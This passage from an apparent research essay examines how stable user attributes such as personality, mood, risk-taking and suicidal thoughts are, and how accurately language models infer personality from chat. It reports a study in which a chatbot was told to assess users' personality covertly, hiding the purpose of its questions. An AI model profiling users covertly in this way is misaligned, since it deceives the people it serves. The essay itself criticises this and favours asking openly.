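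An ICC from one score per occasion estimates the trait share of the variation, as long as the trait stays constant and the effects of one occasion don't carry over to the next. It does not give the occasion share. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applies LST ideas to Reddit posts and describes 74% of the variation as state, but this figure is 1 minus the ICC, so it also includes measurement error.

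Two hypothetical systems could both produce anxiety scores with an ICC of 0.26. In the first, the other 74% of the variance is all measurement error, so users' real anxiety never changes. With enough conversations, the stored average would match each user's real anxiety in the next one. In the second, the 74% is all real change, so the limit of √*r* applies and the average can never correlate with users' real anxiety in the next conversation at more than about 0.51. The first system's developer should keep collecting scores, while the second's should pay more attention to what the user is typing now, but neither can tell from the ICC alone which system they have.

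A safeguard that looks for change in a user, such as a sudden drop in mood, depends on within-subject reliability. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, define this as the occasion variance divided by the sum of the occasion and error variances. It is the share of the variation in a person's scores over time that reflects real change. In the example it is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.45, so more than half of that variation would be measurement error even though the overall reliability is 0.70.

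### Fitting the model to chat histories

To estimate these shares for scores taken from chat, a developer would need several conversations from each of many users, a way to link each user's conversations, and at least two separate scores from every conversation. The developer could score the odd-numbered and even-numbered messages separately. Scoring the first and second halves would work less well, because a user's mood may shift during the conversation. Single-message conversations would be unusable, so the results would mostly describe people who chat at length.

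Running the scoring program twice on the same messages does not create a second indicator. LLMs can give different answers to identical input, and *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) uses repeated scoring to separate this randomness from the systematic part of a score. But a program that misreads a user's dark humour as despair may well make the same mistake twice. The program should also be given only the half of the conversation it is scoring. If one misleading message affects the scores for both halves, the statistical model will treat the shared error as a real state.

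Even careful splitting leaves some of this problem. If a user pastes in a long message from a distressed friend and asks how to reply, both sets of messages would look distressed. Replication Index, a psychology blog, explains that repeated testing cannot distinguish real states from systematic measurement errors, so researchers need several methods. For a chatbot, a second method might be to ask users who agree a few short questions after a conversation.

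The developer must also decide whether to collect more messages from each conversation or more conversations. *The Label Defines the Timescale* (2026) gives a formula for how well an average recovers the trait. It covers *D* occasions, far enough apart that the state on one does not carry over to the next, with *M* scored segments on each. In terms of the three shares for a single segment, the formula is

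share of the average's variation due to the trait = trait share / (trait share + occasion share / *D* + error share / (*D* × *M*)).

Suppose the lasting trait accounts for 0.45 of the variance in scores from single messages, the passing state for 0.25 and measurement error for 0.30. The trait's share of the variance in the average score is then 0.62 for ten messages from a single conversation and 0.89 for one message from each of ten conversations. More messages from the single conversation would add very little, since even an unlimited number would raise the share to only 0.64. A long conversation may reveal a lot about a user's state, but it still counts as only one occasion when estimating a trait.

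### Published estimates

Psychologists have estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting traits, passing states and measurement error, but they used questionnaires and clinical ratings, not chat messages. Their estimates vary a good deal, and the wording of a measure is not a reliable guide to what it captures.

Nacke and Mayer reanalysed reports from 114 working adults about narcissistic admiration, the tendency to maintain a grand view of oneself through self-promotion. Twice a day on ten working days, participants rated how well words such as "glorious" and "superior" described how they felt "right now". Although these ratings were about the moment, the trait share of the whole scale was 0.81 and the occasion share was 0.14. Nacke and Mayer note that trait questionnaires often have occasion shares of this size, and they doubt that narcissistic admiration behaves like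 a state. A chatbot's "current mood" score could likewise mostly reflect how a user generally writes.

The within-subject reliability of the same scale was 0.73. The participants' feelings about themselves changed little, but most of the change the scale detected was real. Single items had trait shares of 0.63 to 0.74, but their within-subject reliabilities were only 0.12 to 0.48.

*A Latent Trait Model for Multivariate Longitudinal Data* (Nussbaum, Potgieter and Chmielewski, 2017) analyses the answers of 440 students who took the Big Five Inventory twice within two months. It reports results for the ten Openness items, estimated by two methods. On average, the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in an item and the occasion of testing for 13% by one method, and for 39% and 10% by the other. Error accounted for about half by either method.

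Items varied widely around these averages. The trait accounted for 65% to 74% of the variation in the best item, while error accounted for 99% in another. The estimates also depended on the method. For the item "is original, comes up with new ideas", the estimated occasion share was 0.15 by one method and 0.24 by the other, from the same answers. A developer deciding whether an attribute is stable enough to store would want a more precise estimate.

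Low mood, anxiety and irritability matter more to safety systems than openness does. In the study of mothers, lasting differences accounted for roughly 32% to 45% of the variation in the irritability items. *Latent state-trait structure of BPRS subscales* analyses clinicians' ratings of people at high risk of psychosis or in their first episode, made on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale at five visits over a year. Trait shares averaged 0.81 for negative symptoms (such as emotional withdrawal), 0.57 for affectivity (the subscale closest to anxiety and depression) and only 0.13 for excitement.

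| Measure | People and timing | Trait share | Occasion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic admiration, whole scale | 114 working adults, up to 20 reports in two weeks | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Openness, average of ten single items | 440 students, twice within two months | 0.36–0.39 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Irritability, single items | Mothers, repeated questionnaires | 0.32–0.45 | At most 0.55–0.68 |
| Negative symptoms | Psychosis-risk and first-episode patients, five visits in a year | 0.81 | At most 0.19 |
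| Affectivity | The same patients | 0.57 | At most 0.43 |
| Excitement | The same patients | 0.13 | At most 0.87 |

In the last four rows, the upper limit is 1 minus the trait share, and some of that is error. The rows also do not rank the attributes, because a whole scale averages out error that affects a single item, and people have less time to change in two weeks than in a year.

The trait share of the affectivity ratings was 0.31 at the first visit, 0.83 at six months and 0.53 at a year. The first figure may be low because people often first see a psychiatric service during a crisis, when temporary distress accounts for more of the difference between patients. If the same is true of chatbot users, a system that creates a profile when someone first seems distressed does so when the score is least informative about their usual level.

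All but the clinical ratings rely on people's answers about themselves. Bader, Columbus and colleagues, in *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures*, observe that researchers usually measure personality states with ad hoc questions that have little connection to theory. They propose using LST theory to choose and evaluate the questions. A low trait share may therefore mean either that an attribute changes or that the questions about it were poorly written.

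### When the trait itself changes

The simple model treats the trait as fixed. Steyer and Schmitt (1990) defined a trait as an enduring property of a person, "at least with respect to ...", which may be only the two weeks of a study. Over longer periods, people recover from illnesses, grow up and learn from experience. The 17-year-old who has finished treatment for anorexia went into it to change something lasting.

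In 2015, Steyer and three co-authors revised the theory in *A theory of states and traits revised*, starting from four facts: observations are fallible, they always happen in some situation, they always involve a particular method, and "there is no person without a past". In the revised theory, a trait belongs to a person at a particular time, so experience can alter it. A researcher may still assume that the trait stays constant during a study, but this is now an explicit assumption to check against the data. The revised theory also ties traits and states to the method of observation, so there is no reason to expect a trait share from a questionnaire to hold for scores taken from chat.

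*Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, a study of smokers' moods, lists three reasons why someone's scores may differ over time: a long-term change in the trait, a short-term fluctuation and measurement error. Geiser, Keller and colleagues show in *Distinguishing state variability from trait change in longitudinal data* that a latent state-trait (LST) model can hide the long-term change if the researcher lets the relation between the trait and its indicators differ from one occasion to the next. When people's traits have changed, such a model can misstate how much of the variation in their scores comes from the trait and how much from the occasion.

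The same problem could easily arise with chat histories. If a developer replaces the scoring model in June, and the new one gives blunt messages higher hostility scores, blunt users will seem to have become more hostile. To compare scores from before and after the change, the developer would have to rescore the old conversations with the new model.

David Kenny and Alex Zautra took a different approach in 1995 with their trait-state-error model. Researchers now call it STARTS, for stable trait, autoregressive trait and state, and *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness* applies it to children's emotional symptoms. It divides a score as follows:

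score = stable trait + slowly changing part + remainder.

A fixed proportion of the slowly changing part carries over from one occasion to the next, and new influences add to it each time. Losing a job, for instance, might raise someone's anxiety for months, with less effect each month. The simple LST model cannot represent effects that last longer than one occasion but are not permanent.

The slowly changing part of a score can be large. Usami (2026), in *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model*, cites a study that measured emotional exhaustion in 5,509 Australian school principals on eight occasions. The stable trait and the slowly changing part accounted for almost equal shares of the variation, and the remainder for somewhat less. A system that stored a principal's exhaustion score as a fixed trait would therefore treat much temporary strain as permanent. If it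 discarded the score after each conversation, it would lose information that was still useful.

STARTS needs only one score per occasion but at least four occasions, because it relies on how quickly correlations fall as the gap between occasions grows. Like the ICC, it does not separate very brief states from measurement error, so the remaining variance, which researchers call "state", contains both.

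The model is also hard to estimate because quite different divisions of the variance can fit the same data almost equally well. Usami generated data that followed the STARTS model exactly and then tried to recover the parts. With 200 people, four occasions, a remainder of 30% and a carry-over of 0.3, the standard method produced an impossible or virtually zero variance in 67% of attempts. With 1,000 people and eight occasions, this fell to 11%.

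Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values, avoided such results in all of Usami's conditions. However, when the data contain little information, the prior assumptions have more influence on the estimates, and poor assumptions can bias them considerably. Usami observes that when the standard method fails, researchers often change the model or drop some participants or occasions until they get acceptable numbers. A developer reading a published division of variance should check how many people and occasions it is based on.

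The time between occasions can change the estimated trait share, even when the model can be estimated without problems. Suppose a stable trait accounts for 0.35 of the variance, a slowly changing part for another 0.35 and the remainder for 0.30. If half of the slowly changing part carries over from one week to the next, scores would correlate at about 0.37 four weeks apart, 0.53 one week apart and 0.67 one day apart. The simple LST model treats the whole of each correlation as trait variance. A developer who compared conversations a day apart would therefore report nearly twice the trait share that another developer would report for the same users from conversations four weeks apart.

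Measurement error has the opposite effect, making states seem shorter than they are. *Measurement Error and Person Specific Reliability in Multilevel Autoregressive Modeling* warns that psychologists who model such carry-over largely neglect this error. In the same example, if the remainder is all error, a researcher who removed the stable trait but ignored the error would estimate a weekly carry-over of about 0.27 instead of 0.5. Users would seem to recover much faster than they do, so a safeguard that relied on the estimate might drop a warning about someone still in trouble.

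Chat users also return at irregular times, perhaps five times in one bad week and then not for two months. Geiser, Bishop and colleagues show how a multilevel version of the LST model can handle data in which the number and timing of reports vary from person to person, and they apply it to 158 young people who reported their mood about 23 times each. But their version treats the occasion effects as unrelated to one another, which is doubtful for five conversations in the same bad week. A developer could keep only conversations that are some weeks apart, though this would discard most of the data on the users who were struggling.

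## How long different attributes of a user last

A developer who stores something about a user has to decide how long to rely on it. For most attributes, the best evidence is rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep the same rank relative to one another over time. Researchers measure it by giving the same people the same test on two dates and correlating the scores, which produces a retest correlation.

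Real change and measurement error both lower a retest correlation, but only real change makes a stored label go out of date. A short gap between tests helps isolate the error. For *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (2022), Henry, Thielmann and colleagues gave people a personality questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. Personality has little time to change in 13 days, so most of the disagreement between the two sets of scores must come from measurement error or passing moods.

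### Personality

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. Over 6.7 years, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of children who were above average on a trait would still be above average 6.7 years later, compared with about 77% of 50- to 70-year-olds who started above average.

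Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality stability and change*, analysed newer studies of 178,503 people. They also found that stability rises through early life, but saw little sign of a further increase after 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found an inverted U, with stability falling again late in life. The three studies disagree about older adults, but all found that personality is less stable in young people than in midlife. The safety layer that Tan and colleagues built for teenagers treats personality as one of a user's stable attributes, which fits poorly with these findings.

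Even adult personality changes a good deal over a very long period. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed Americans from adolescence for 50 years and found an average correlation of 0.23 between their trait scores at the start and end, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error.

Three rounds of testing allow a researcher to estimate how much of a low correlation is error. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) applies a method that David Heise published in 1969 to a survey of Americans in midlife, with rounds about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.78 between the first and second rounds, 0.80 between the second and third, and 0.72 between the first and third. If change simply accumulated and the test were perfect, the last figure would be 0.78 × 0.80, or 0.62. Random error would explain why it is higher, because error lowers each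 correlation once and so lowers the product of two correlations twice. That gives

reliability = (0.78 × 0.80) / 0.72 = 0.87

real stability over 20 years = 0.72 / 0.87 = 0.83.

The observed correlation is 0.72. On this calculation, measurement error accounts for 0.13 of the 0.28 gap between that and a perfect correlation, and real change over two decades accounts for only 0.15.

Three rounds of data aren't enough to distinguish measurement error from a part of the trait that never changes. A permanent part would stop correlations from falling after a while, which would also make the 20-year correlation higher than the product. James Conley, whose 1984 review the post set out to test, commented that people who answer the same questionnaire repeatedly may also look more stable than they are.

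### A correlation that stops falling

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, built a model that allows for a part that never changes. It divides the reliable variation between people into a lasting part and a changing part, which together add up to 1. A proportion *s* of the changing part survives each year. After *t* years,

retest correlation = reliability × (lasting part + changing part × *s*^*t*).

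As *t* grows, *s*^*t* shrinks towards zero and the correlation levels off at reliability × lasting part. This is Kenny and Zautra's trait-state-error model, adapted to combine correlations from many studies.

Anusic and Schimmack put the lasting part of personality at 83%, but *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (Schimmack, 2019) later described the model's estimates as about 70% lasting and 30% changing, with *s* at 0.3. The first column of correlations below uses the later figures because they include a value for *s*. The second uses Schimmack's estimates for neuroticism, a lasting part of 67% and an *s* of 0.79, from a representative German panel whose members answered personality questions four times between 2005 and 2017. Reliability is set to 1 in both columns, so they show only real change.

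| Time since the first test | Personality, combined studies | Neuroticism, German panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 6 months | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 2 years | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4 years | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 years | 0.70 | 0.69 |

If the lasting part were 83%, the floor would be 0.83 instead of 0.70. Figures from a real questionnaire would be lower throughout. With a reliability of 0.80, for instance, the first column would start just below 0.80 and level off at 0.56.

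The columns match for the long run but differ for the first few years, where the German data seem more believable. With *s* at 0.3, nearly all change is over within four years, so the correlation over 20 years should be about the same as over 10. But in the American survey, the correlation for neuroticism fell from about 0.79 over 10 years to 0.72 over 20.

On either column's figures, a chatbot that scores an adult's neuroticism correctly in January will still have a good guide to the trait in July. If a personality label turns out to be wrong after six months, it was probably wrong when the system saved it. Even a correct label is a weak guide to any single conversation, though.

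Rank-order stability also does not measure changes that everyone shares. Bleidorn and colleagues found that young people's average scores shift towards greater maturity while their ranks become more stable. A teenager could remain the most impulsive person in their class and still fall below a fixed threshold for "impulsive" by age 20. This matters less in adulthood, as Schimmack found no consistent trend in the German averages over 12 years.

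A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Some people describe themselves favourably whatever the question, and in the German panel about 64% of the variation in this habit was lasting, almost as much as for the traits themselves. A program that scored a confident tone as emotional stability could give a user the same wrong score for years.

### Willingness to take risks

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 358 measures of risk preference from surveys of 579,114 people. In some, people report how willing they are to take risks. In others, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking or smoking. In a third group, they perform tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

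Fitting the Anusic and Schimmack model to all three types of measure gave an average reliability of 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency and 0.25 for tasks. Two scores from a typical task would therefore correlate at about 0.25 even if nobody had changed. Someone who saw only that correlation could mistake the task's poor measurement for rapid change in people's appetite for risk. Reliability for the frequency questions ranged from 0.18 for unethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking.

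*Measuring Risk Preference* (Bagaïni, 2023) cites German data covering ten years in which willingness to take risks had a stability of 0.4 to 0.5. If those questions had the average reliability of 0.61, correcting for measurement error would raise the stability to about 0.66 to 0.82. Overall, Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-reported risk preference was somewhat less stable than the Big Five personality traits, and that willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age.

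Disagreement between measures of risk-taking is a bigger problem for a stored "risk-taker" label than change over time. Even on the same day, the average correlation between measures was 0.17. Willingness to take risks correlated at 0.15 with behaviour in risk-taking tasks and at 0.06 with how often people reported doing risky things. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in agreement between pairs of measures. A developer would do better to store "smokes" or "trades on borrowed money" than a general appetite for risk, since it is at least clear what would have to change for a narrow label to become wrong.

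### Facts and roles

A user's date of birth never changes, but the label "under 18" becomes wrong when they turn 18. If a service's minors were spread evenly between their 13th and 18th birthdays, a fifth of them would become adults within a year. A system that stores dates of birth can update the label on the right day, but one that has only estimated age groups will go on treating some adults as children until it estimates again.

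Pregnancy also has a predictable end. A user who mentions it in March will not still be pregnant the following March, although some of the same cautions about medicines may apply if they are breastfeeding. The system shouldn't wait for the user to announce the change, because someone who has lost a pregnancy may never mention the loss to a chatbot, and a cheerful reminder about prenatal vitamins would then be cruel.

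Occupations and caring duties usually end on dates that can't be known in advance, and a user's stored label becomes wrong all at once. Suppose one in ten people in some role leaves it each year. After three years, about 73% of the stored labels would still be right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and after ten years about 35%. This share would keep falling towards zero, whereas the curve for personality levels off above zero. Asking "are you still looking after your father?" would be more reliable than inferring the answer from writing style.

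How long expertise lasts is harder to estimate. A nurse who leaves the profession loses the role at once but keeps most of the knowledge for years, and a student may go from novice to competent in one term. General mental ability is a poor proxy for expertise because it changes so slowly, and measuring it does not show whether someone's knowledge of drug interactions is current. Conley estimated that differences in IQ scores have a year-to-year stability of 0.99, which implies a correlation of 0.67 after 40 years. The meta-analysis by Breit et al. (2024) also found cognitive ability highly stable from adolescence to late adulthood.

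### Well-being and depression

Feelings about life are less stable than personality. Anusic and Schimmack found that changing factors accounted for 42% to 56% of the reliable variation in life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect (how good or bad people usually feel), compared with 17% for personality. With measurement error removed, the correlation between two measurements of these attributes therefore levels off at between 0.44 and 0.58 as the time between them grows. Of 100 people whose well-being was above average, about 65 to 70 would be above average many years later.

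Changes in well-being also lasted longer than changes in personality. Someone whose spirits fall after a divorce may feel low for a long time, but not permanently. Measures of affect were less reliable than the others because people's mood at the time influenced their answers, which partly explains why affect scores fluctuate. Once Anusic and Schimmack allowed for this, people's usual affect was as stable as the rest of their well-being.

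Under the usual diagnostic criteria, an episode of depression must last at least two weeks. Many last for months and some for years, and people who have had one are more likely than others to have another. An inference that a user is depressed can therefore become false within a few months, though it remains true and useful to know that they have had depression.

How long a label of depression stays correct depends partly on when the system notices the illness. Suppose half of all episodes last two months and the other half last ten, for an average of six. At any given moment, five in six of the people who are depressed will be in a long episode, because those episodes last five times as long. If a system detects depression at a random moment, the episode will continue for a little over four months on average. If users mostly turn to a chatbot in a sudden crisis, more of the episodes the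 system detects would be short, and its labels would go out of date sooner.

Symptom scores are more stable than the word "episode" suggests. Among psychiatric patients, lasting differences between people accounted for over half the variation in ratings of affectivity (roughly, anxiety and depression). A high score is therefore some evidence of a user's usual level, but it needs a date. A profile could record "described two months of low mood, April" and leave open whether the person has recovered.

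### Suicidal thoughts

Suicidal thoughts may change too quickly for even a date to be precise enough. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes an experience-sampling study by Kleiman and colleagues (2017), in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, with no clear trend over the month. A person could go from mild to intense thoughts within a few hours.

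This count of large jumps doesn't by itself show that the thoughts changed, because random noise in the ratings can also produce many jumps. If a person's suicidal thoughts stayed constant but their ratings varied randomly around a fixed level in a bell curve, about 48% of the ratings would differ from the previous one by at least one standard deviation of that person's ratings.

Patterns that random error would not produce are better evidence of real change. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* followed 51 patients aged 12 to 18 in three German psychiatric hospitals, asking about suicidal thoughts seven times a day for a week. The thoughts varied substantially within each patient, and they varied with the time of day, the day of the week and physical activity. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* found that psychotherapy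 outpatients' suicidal thoughts changed from moment to moment with their sense of being trapped by their own thoughts and feelings. That evidence is somewhat weaker, since answering carelessly or gloomily could affect both ratings.

*Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 such studies, concluded that suicidal thoughts vary substantially over time, even though some of the studies used a single yes-or-no question, which cannot register a change from faint to intense thoughts. According to *Advances in Research on Adolescent Suicide and a High Priority Agenda*, emerging evidence suggests that these thoughts vary at least as much within one person over hours as they do between people. If half the variation is within people, the correlation between a user's long-run average and their thoughts at a particular moment can be no higher than about 0.71.

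Most participants in this research were patients or had recently attempted suicide, so the figures may not hold for chatbot users in general. The studies are also short. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* attributes this to the burden of answering many questions. It followed outpatients in Madrid for six months, with only a few questions a day.

A user's history still matters. Fluid vulnerability theory describes suicide risk as acute episodes against a background of lasting vulnerability, and people with several past attempts tend to have more variable suicidal thoughts. A past attempt is a good reason to stay alert for longer than one evening. But a calm conversation at lunchtime is weak evidence that the same user is safe at midnight. Some theories hold that the most dangerous state may begin only hours or minutes before a suicidal act, in which case a profile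 that updates overnight would update too late.

### Intentions

An intention may last for a single message or for months. Someone locked out of their house may ask how to open the door, then no longer need to know ten minutes later because a locksmith has come. Someone who has spent months planning to harm a former partner might ask the same question.

How long an intention lasts depends on its purpose, so there is no typical figure. A stored record that a user asked about opening locks stays true, but a stored guess that the user intends to break in may have been wrong at the time and may be out of date by the next message.

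### How often to check

Checking more often helps only if the new reading is accurate enough. Suppose a system has averaged many conversations into a neuroticism score with a reliability of 0.90, and a year later it scores one new conversation with a reliability of 0.30. If real stability over a year is 0.93, as in the German estimate, the old score would correlate with the user's present neuroticism at about 0.88 (√0.90 × 0.93). The new score would correlate at only about 0.55 (√0.30), so replacing the old score with it would make the profile much less accurate.

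For a fast-changing state, by contrast, a rough new reading can be more accurate than a carefully averaged older score. If people's real distress last week correlated at only 0.4 with their distress tonight, such a score from last week would correlate with tonight's distress at 0.38, less than the new reading would.

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a clinical standard. It assumes the system can get a reasonably accurate new reading, ideally by asking the user.

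| Attribute | Typical persistence | Source | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Permanent, though "under 18" ends on a known day | The calendar | At the 18th birthday |
| Adult personality | Correlation of 0.64 to 0.74 over 6.7 years, including error | Roberts and DelVecchio | Every few years |
| Personality in childhood and the college years | Correlation of 0.31 to 0.54 over 6.7 years, including error | Roberts and DelVecchio | About once a year |
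| Willingness to take risks | Somewhat less stable than the Big Five | Bagaïni and colleagues | Every year or two, separately for money, health and so on |
| Occupation, expertise, caring duties | Until an event such as a new job, or gradual learning | Depends on the role | When an answer depends on it |
| Life satisfaction, self-esteem, usual mood | About half the reliable variation is lasting | Anusic and Schimmack | Every few months |
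| Pregnancy | Up to about nine months | Biology | Before any advice that depends on it, and by the due date |
| Depressive episode | At least two weeks, often months, and may return | Diagnostic criteria | Every few weeks |
| Suicidal thoughts | Can change within hours | *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* | In every conversation, and again as it continues |
| Intention | From one message to many months | Depends on the purpose | At every relevant request |

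## How accurately personality can be read from text

Even a trait that lasts for years is useful to a chatbot only if the chatbot can infer it from what the user types. Researchers usually test this by asking people to fill in a personality questionnaire and supply text, such as Facebook posts, an essay or a conversation. A program scores each person's traits from the text alone, and the researchers correlate those scores with the questionnaire scores.

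A high correlation means that the program and the questionnaire rank people in much the same order, but the scores themselves can still be wrong. If a program rated everyone's neuroticism 1.5 points too low on a five-point scale, the correlation would stay the same, but a safeguard set to switch on at a score of 4 would almost never do so.

### Three generations of method

The oldest programs count words. They use a dictionary that sorts words into categories, such as first-person pronouns or negative emotions, and calculate the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. Researchers then look for categories that correlate with a trait. This method ignores context. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I keep doing things I'm supposed to enjoy, but nothing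 lands anymore". The sentence describes a loss of pleasure, but a program that counts words might record "enjoy" as a positive emotion.

The next generation of methods uses models trained on texts from many people, along with their questionnaire scores. A model learns which features of a text go with high or low scores, then predicts scores for new people. Gregory Park and colleagues published a well-known example in 2015, trained on the posts of tens of thousands of Facebook users. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes that model's accuracy as close to or better than that of people judging from limited cues. In 2024, Hinds and Joinson published a meta-analysis comparing human and computer judgements of personality from digital data. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues,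 2026) summarises the meta-analytic evidence on older methods as modest correlations that vary considerably with the trait, the platform and the model.

The newest method is to prompt a general-purpose language model with the text and an instruction, such as to rate the writer from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. Researchers call this "zero-shot" scoring because the model has seen no examples of texts paired with questionnaire scores. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate Facebook users from their posts, and found an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' questionnaire scores.

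Prompting a language model to judge personality takes fewer resources than training a system for the task, but it has not always been more accurate. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts expressed each trait. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. Adding detailed trait descriptions to the prompt made the models more likely to find a trait in any text. Older trained systems usually classify 55% to 65% of the same essays correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. If scores follow a bell curve, 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between predicted and measured scores.

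### A chatbot that asks and a chatbot that helps

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested how much the chatbot's own behaviour matters. Each of 566 Americans sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which is now an old model, and then filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with one of three instructions:

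- *Assessment:* have a natural conversation and rate the user's Big Five traits, without revealing this.
- *Acquaintance:* have a natural conversation and get a sense of the user's character.
- *Assistant:* be a helpful assistant.

The researchers also told some participants to chat as they would with a person they had just met, and others to use the chatbot as they normally would. GPT-4 then rated each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

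The average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the questionnaire was 0.44 for the assessing chatbot, 0.22 for the one getting acquainted and 0.12 for the assistant. Of 100 people whom GPT-4 scored above average on a trait, about 65 would therefore also score above average on the questionnaire with the assessing chatbot, but only about 54 with the assistant. The researchers' instructions to participants made no significant difference.

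The table gives the correlations for participants who used the chatbot as they normally would. Its last column is closest to ordinary use.

| Trait | Assessment | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

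Each column covers only about 90 people, so most of these figures could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. The two highest figures in the last column, for agreeableness and neuroticism, have 95% confidence intervals that run from just below zero to almost 0.4. Peters and colleagues count both as statistically significant because they tested only for positive correlations, but neither would be significant in the more usual two-sided test. Across both sets of participants, nine of the ten correlations for the assistant were positive, so the transcripts probably contained a little information about personality.

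The drop for neuroticism matters most for safety because neurotic people are more prone to anxiety and low mood. GPT-4 could identify these users fairly well after a conversation about their lives, but hardly at all after only helping them with their requests.

A service could therefore learn much more by having its chatbot ask questions. Participants found the chatbot that assessed their personality about as natural and pleasant as the one that tried to get acquainted with them, and more humanlike than the one that acted as an assistant. But the assessing chatbot hid the purpose of its questions. RAISE, Wu, Sun and colleagues' agent, asks openly for the facts it needs. This is more honest, and it is more useful when the danger depends on facts such as a user's medicines rather than traits such as neuroticism.

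GPT-4's ratings were also too low. For neuroticism, they were about 1.7 points below the questionnaire scores of participants under 37 and about 1.4 points below those of older participants. A developer who wanted to use a fixed threshold would first have to correct for this, possibly by different amounts for different age groups.

Peters and colleagues suggest that longer or repeated conversations could improve accuracy. The gain depends on how well scores from different conversations with the same person agree. If a score from one conversation correlates at *v* with the questionnaire, and scores from any two conversations correlate at *c* with each other, then for an average over *k* conversations

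correlation with the questionnaire = *v* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

Suppose *v* is 0.11, as in the last column of the table, and *c* is 0.2. Twenty conversations would raise the correlation to about 0.22, but no number of conversations would raise it above about 0.25. Paid participants may reveal less than people who turn to a chatbot with a real problem, so *v* may be higher in practice. Researchers can test this with donated ChatGPT histories.

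### Conflicting results from newer models

In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score the Big Five traits of two groups of people, one that had said aloud whatever came to mind and one that had kept daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's own questionnaire answers about as well as, or better than, ratings by friends and relatives typically do. The average of the models' scores agreed best.

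Ringwald and colleagues used the same video diaries to score mental health problems. For about two weeks, 108 adults spent roughly a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, including how they had behaved and felt. They also filled in a daily 81-item survey about their symptoms and behaviour. When the scores from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were averaged, their mean correlation with the survey across five kinds of problem was 0.42. The highest correlation was 0.61, for negative affectivity, which is close to neuroticism.

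The models also detected some of each person's day-to-day changes, with an average correlation of 0.28. This is encouraging for safeguards that look for passing states, although the diary prompt asked people directly how they had felt.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found only weak correlations between language models' estimates of people's personalities and their questionnaire results. It used 555 interviews from five earlier studies of how people cope with stress. The interviewees were firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year college students and other adults. They talked about the previous day, difficulties in their lives, how they were coping, and recent good and bad events. Three models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, estimated the answers and trait scores of the 518 people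 who had completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The highest correlation was 0.27 for any item ("tends to be lazy") and 0.25 for any trait (conscientiousness).

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-5 Mini, a newer model that did no better. Its scores correlated at 0.20 with conscientiousness and at −0.11 with extraversion. None of the four models achieved a correlation above 0.07 for neuroticism, according to the tables in *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025).

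In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported another test of GPT-5 Mini on the same interviews, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.16. Its scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were wrong by more than 1.4 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving everyone the group's average score would have produced smaller errors, because people's average distance from the mean cannot be larger than the standard deviation, which was 1.30 for conscientiousness and 1.13 for agreeableness.

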